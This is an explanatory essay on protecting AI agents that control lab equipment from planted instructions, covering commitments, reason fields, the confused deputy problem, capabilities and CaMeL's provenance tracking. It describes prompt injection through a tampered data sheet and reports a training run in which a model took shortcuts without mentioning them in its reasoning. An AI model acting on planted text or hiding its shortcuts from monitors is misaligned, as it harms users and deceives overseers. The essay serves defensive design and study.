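Suppose a program's only memory is the last reading from a thermometer on a heating block, and that reading is 60. The program knows the block's temperature if the reading is 60 only when the block is at 60 °C. If the thermometer can stick at 60 while the block cools, the program doesn't know the temperature, because its memory would be the same with a cold block. This test is precise and doesn't depend on what the designer intended.

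The test requires the program itself and a model of everything it interacts with, so a customer cannot run it if the company keeps its code secret. It is also infeasible for a language model, whose state includes the whole text it is working from and billions of learned numbers. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, aimed for a language whose rules an independent observer could check. He offered his own language, which has four message types, as a proof of concept and not as a serious proposal for a standard.

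Another reply is to require every machine to run the same kind of program. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) accept that it has been extremely difficult to give speech-act messages a satisfactory meaning. They define the messages by their effects on programs written in AgentSpeak, a language in which beliefs are ordinary entries that an engineer can look up. This solves the problem for AgentSpeak, but it removes what made MIDI useful, the freedom to build each machine differently inside.

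### Promises instead of intentions

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Someone who bids at an auction owes the money if the bid wins, whatever the bidder privately intended. Similarly, a selling agent that quotes a price could be bound to honour it for a stated period, and an observer could check from the messages alone whether it did.

The laboratory could apply this idea by requiring its agent to promise, before heating anything, to keep the sample below 65 °C and to file a temperature log within ten minutes of finishing. A supervisor could check both promises against a thermometer and the log. The deadline matters because, as Schneider's result implies, no finite trace can show that a promise to file the log eventually has been broken.

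But an agent acting on planted text can keep both promises. Commitments let an observer judge an agent's conduct without determining its purpose, as Singh intended. They work well for holding a seller to a price, but they would not have saved the chemist's cold sample unless the agent had also promised to heat only what she asked it to heat. To check that promise, an observer would have to find out what she asked.

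The history of agent communication languages suggests that adding a short list of purposes to a narrow interface, such as experiment, calibration and cleaning, may work badly. These languages used a small set of general-purpose message types, and Chopra and Singh report that the standard meanings rarely fitted because applications varied so much. Developers therefore added further meanings without documenting them. Agents that used KQML, a forerunner of FIPA's language, were notorious for sending nearly everything as a variant of "tell". Chopra and Singh recommend letting each application define its own message types in terms of commitments, instead of using a fixed set. MCP lets developers define their own tools, but its definitions contain no commitments.

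### A field for the reason

The laboratory could require the agent to explain itself by filling in a field called "reason" in every call to the heater. For the chemist's order, the agent might enter "protocol 12, step 4".

This field would help a supervisor work out what went wrong. If the agent acted on the planted text and accurately entered "instruction in supplier's data sheet", the supervisor could quickly find the cause in the log. The field is more useful if it refers to something outside the agent that a program can check. If the agent cites step 4 of protocol 12, a program can look up the protocol and refuse the call if that step is a rinse. It can't do this with a free-text reason such as "needed for the experiment". Even when the cited step matches the call, the program can't establish that the step is why the agent sent it, because an agent misled by the data sheet could cite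 the same step.

A sender can also omit its real reason, and training can accidentally encourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was mistakenly extended to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

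If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 it took at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have reported a modest improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. This was one small run on a model that Google did not release, and written reasoning differs from a reason field. Still, the field is probably more exposed to this pressure, because the agent writes it for an inspector. If a gate refuses calls with suspicious reasons and lets the planner try again, the planner has an incentive to find a reason that passes. If developers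 then train the next model on the calls that succeeded, they repeat Google's mistake more slowly.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model on a benchmark created after Google released the model. This ability makes an explanation with no signs of trouble less reassuring, though it isn't evidence of deceit.

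So a laboratory should probably collect reasons and use them to find mistakes, but base refusals on something else. Silent shortcuts were still a minority at the end of Google's run, so reading the reasoning would have caught most shortcuts.

### Whose command it is

The MIDI message 90 3C 40 has no field for a sender. Its channel number identifies the receiver, as does the device number in a Show Control message. A manufacturer's code identifies only a format. If two keyboards send on channel 1 through a box that merges their signals, the synthesizer receives a single stream. If one player releases middle C while the other is still holding it, the Note Off may silence the other player's note.

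MIDI's lack of sender identification hardly mattered in 1983, because anyone who could plug in a cable was already in the room. Commands on a laboratory's network can come from outside the room, but engineers know how to identify the sender. The agent can attach a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. MCP requests now also carry a description of the client, but an unsigned description doesn't prove who sent the request.

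Neither would distinguish the two heating orders. The laboratory's agent sent both from the same computer with the same key, while the chemist really was using it, so the signature would be valid both times.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988, when the programmer Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, a story he called nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In his account, Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, and administrators had given it permission to write there.

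The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It did only what it was allowed to do, but it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the administrators who installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

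The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in the system directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to put output there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were also sensitive, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. The operating system's rule for opening a file grew to contain 14 "ands" and "ors", and each new clause either made a secure program insecure or broke a working one. A laboratory that tries to protect its samples by adding exceptions to a gate can expect the same trouble.

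Tymshare then added a command for switching hats, which let a program declare whose authority it was using. If the compiler had asked to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the system would have refused. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files needed protection too.

The hat command has a further weakness when a language model uses it. A compiler's code can specify in advance that debugging output uses the customer's authority, but a language model would have to decide which hat each action needs. If it takes planted text to be part of the chemist's request, it will mistakenly choose the chemist's hat when acting on that text.

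Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The administrators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it one for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could type its name, but the name alone would not grant access. GNU's *confused deputy* says more generally that the problem can arise when a system separates designating a thing from authorizing its use.

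In the heating call, "B4" designates a sample, but the authority to heat it comes from the agent's standing permission to use the heater. Under Hardy's scheme, the chemist would instead give the agent a capability to heat B4 once, to no more than 60 °C, when she wanted it heated. If she asked only for a summary, the agent would have no capability to send to the heater.

Hardy feared that capabilities would fill up a computer's storage, but his systems usually turned out smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was less happy with systems that added capabilities to the old permissions, some of which had the disadvantages of both. Most AI agents today would have to combine the two, since they work with ordinary files, accounts and web services. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) nonetheless recommends capabilities for AI agents and predicts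 that such agents will increase the number of confused deputies very quickly. Semgrep sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but Hardy's diagnosis does apply to AI agents.

### Planted instructions

A language model usually receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to treat the document's contents as information only. But the model learns this as a tendency and can get it wrong. Prompt injection attacks exploit such mistakes.

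Some developers have concentrated on making the model harder to fool, with good results. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026), in *谷歌推出了个“做题家”*, gives figures from a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 0.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. For a single document, 0.7 percent is a small risk. But an attacker can plant many. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds against the more resistant model would be

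1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Real attempts are not independent, so the same trick may fail a hundred times in a row. The figure still shows why a laboratory might want a protection that works even when the model has been fooled.

### Tracking where each value came from

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built such a protection, called CaMeL, in 2025. It is the best reply to the objection that a gate cannot identify whose command it is checking, because it gives the gate the command's history.

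CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A reading model extracts information from documents but has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it, and before each tool call it checks the labels against that tool's rules.

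If the chemist asks only for a summary, the plan has two steps, reading the sheet and summarizing it. The planning model never reads the planted text, so the text cannot add a third step, such as turning on the heater. It can still distort the summary, which CaMeL does not try to prevent.

Suppose instead that she asks the agent to heat B4 for 30 minutes at whatever temperature the data sheet recommends. The plan might be:

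```
sheet = read_file("datasheet.pdf")
temp = extract(sheet, "recommended temperature in celsius")
heat_sample("B4", temp, 30)
```

An attacker has changed the sheet's figure from 60 to 95. The laboratory has a rule that heating temperatures must come from the user or an approved protocol, and the interpreter checks the call like this:

| Argument | Value | Where it came from | Permitted sources | Result |
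|---|---|---|---|---|
| sample | B4 | the chemist's request | the chemist | pass |
| celsius | 95 | the data sheet | the chemist or an approved protocol | refuse |
| minutes | 30 | the chemist's request | the chemist or an approved protocol | pass |

Arithmetic does not remove a label. If the plan had added 5 to the temperature, the result would still be labeled as coming from the sheet. The reading model's output cannot override the rule, because the interpreter assigns the labels.

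The rule would also have refused the genuine figure of 60, because both figures came from the same source. A label records only where a value came from, so it can't show whether the value is correct. The chemist can approve the temperature herself, but then the protection depends on whether she checks it properly. Alternatively, she can add the supplier to the permitted sources and accept the risk.

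*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL's practical advantages over other defences. CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it without access to the model's internals. It does not search documents for suspicious phrases, a method attackers can easily evade by changing the wording. It also adds protection to a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox allows e-mail, planted text can still get confidential data out in a plausible message, but CaMeL can refuse to send that particular data to that particular person.

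CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, and an undefended agent completed 84 percent. On a typical task, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calls. The extra token use seems acceptable for controlling a heater or making a bank transfer, but perhaps not for searching a thousand web pages.

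Some of the lost tasks cannot be planned in advance. If the chemist asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, the steps are in the e-mail, which the planning model is not allowed to read. Such requests are common in offices, but attackers imitate them, so a system that carried them out freely would lose the protection.

Information can also influence a plan without passing through an argument. Consider this line:

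```
if "enzyme" in sheet: heat_sample("B4", 60, 30)
```

All three values come from the chemist, but the data sheet determines whether the heating happens. CaMeL's strict mode also gives everything inside the condition the sheet's label, which closes this gap but blocks a larger number of harmless calls. Other gaps are harder to close. An observer might learn confidential information from how many times a loop runs or whether the program stops with an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* traces part of the difficulty to CaMeL's restricted form of Python, which keeps features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs. It points to FlowCaml, an older language that checks the flow of information in advance. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted, so a chemist who pastes the contents of the data sheet into her message gives the planted text her authority.

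Some work in 2026 uses parts of this idea without the full system. Soteria requires the amount of a refund to come from a record the agent has looked up, which is a check on origin. The check needs only the trace, because the same number appears in the tool's reply and the later call. It could not detect tampering with the record. The best current approach is probably to combine a resistant model with this kind of tracking for the few tools that can do serious harm.

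### What added fields can settle

A designer who accepts this might add fields to the heating call for everything it leaves out. Each field's usefulness depends largely on who fills it in.

| Added field | Who fills it in | Likely content when the order came from planted text | What a gate can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, with a signature | the agent's signing software | the laboratory's agent, correctly | which program sent the call |
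| Requested by | the planner | "the chemist" | nothing beyond the claim |
| Origin of each value and step | an interpreter outside the model | the data sheet | whether that source may set that value or cause that step |
| Permission | the chemist, as a capability | empty, unless she gave the agent a broad one | whether the call is within the limits she set |
| Reason | the planner | whatever it believes or chooses to write | whether a cited protocol and step exist |

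Of the three questions, whether someone was entitled to order the heating is the easiest to settle with a field in the command, provided that the laboratory has written down who may do what. A gate can check a capability as mechanically as it checks a temperature. The check is only as good as the permissions, and a busy laboratory will be tempted to give its agent one broad capability for every sample, which would bring back the confused deputy problem.

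A command field can reliably show who requested the heating only if software outside the planner has tracked the request from the start. This requires control over the whole route from the chemist's words to the heater, whereas a MIDI receiver needs only the bytes on its cable. If the planner fills in the field itself, the gate has to rely on the same planner whose confusion it is meant to guard against.

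A field can record the purpose of the heating but cannot verify it. If the chemist has the agent heat B4 to spoil a comparison she would rather not publish, the command's signature, origin and permission are all still valid, and its reason field contains "protocol 12, step 4".
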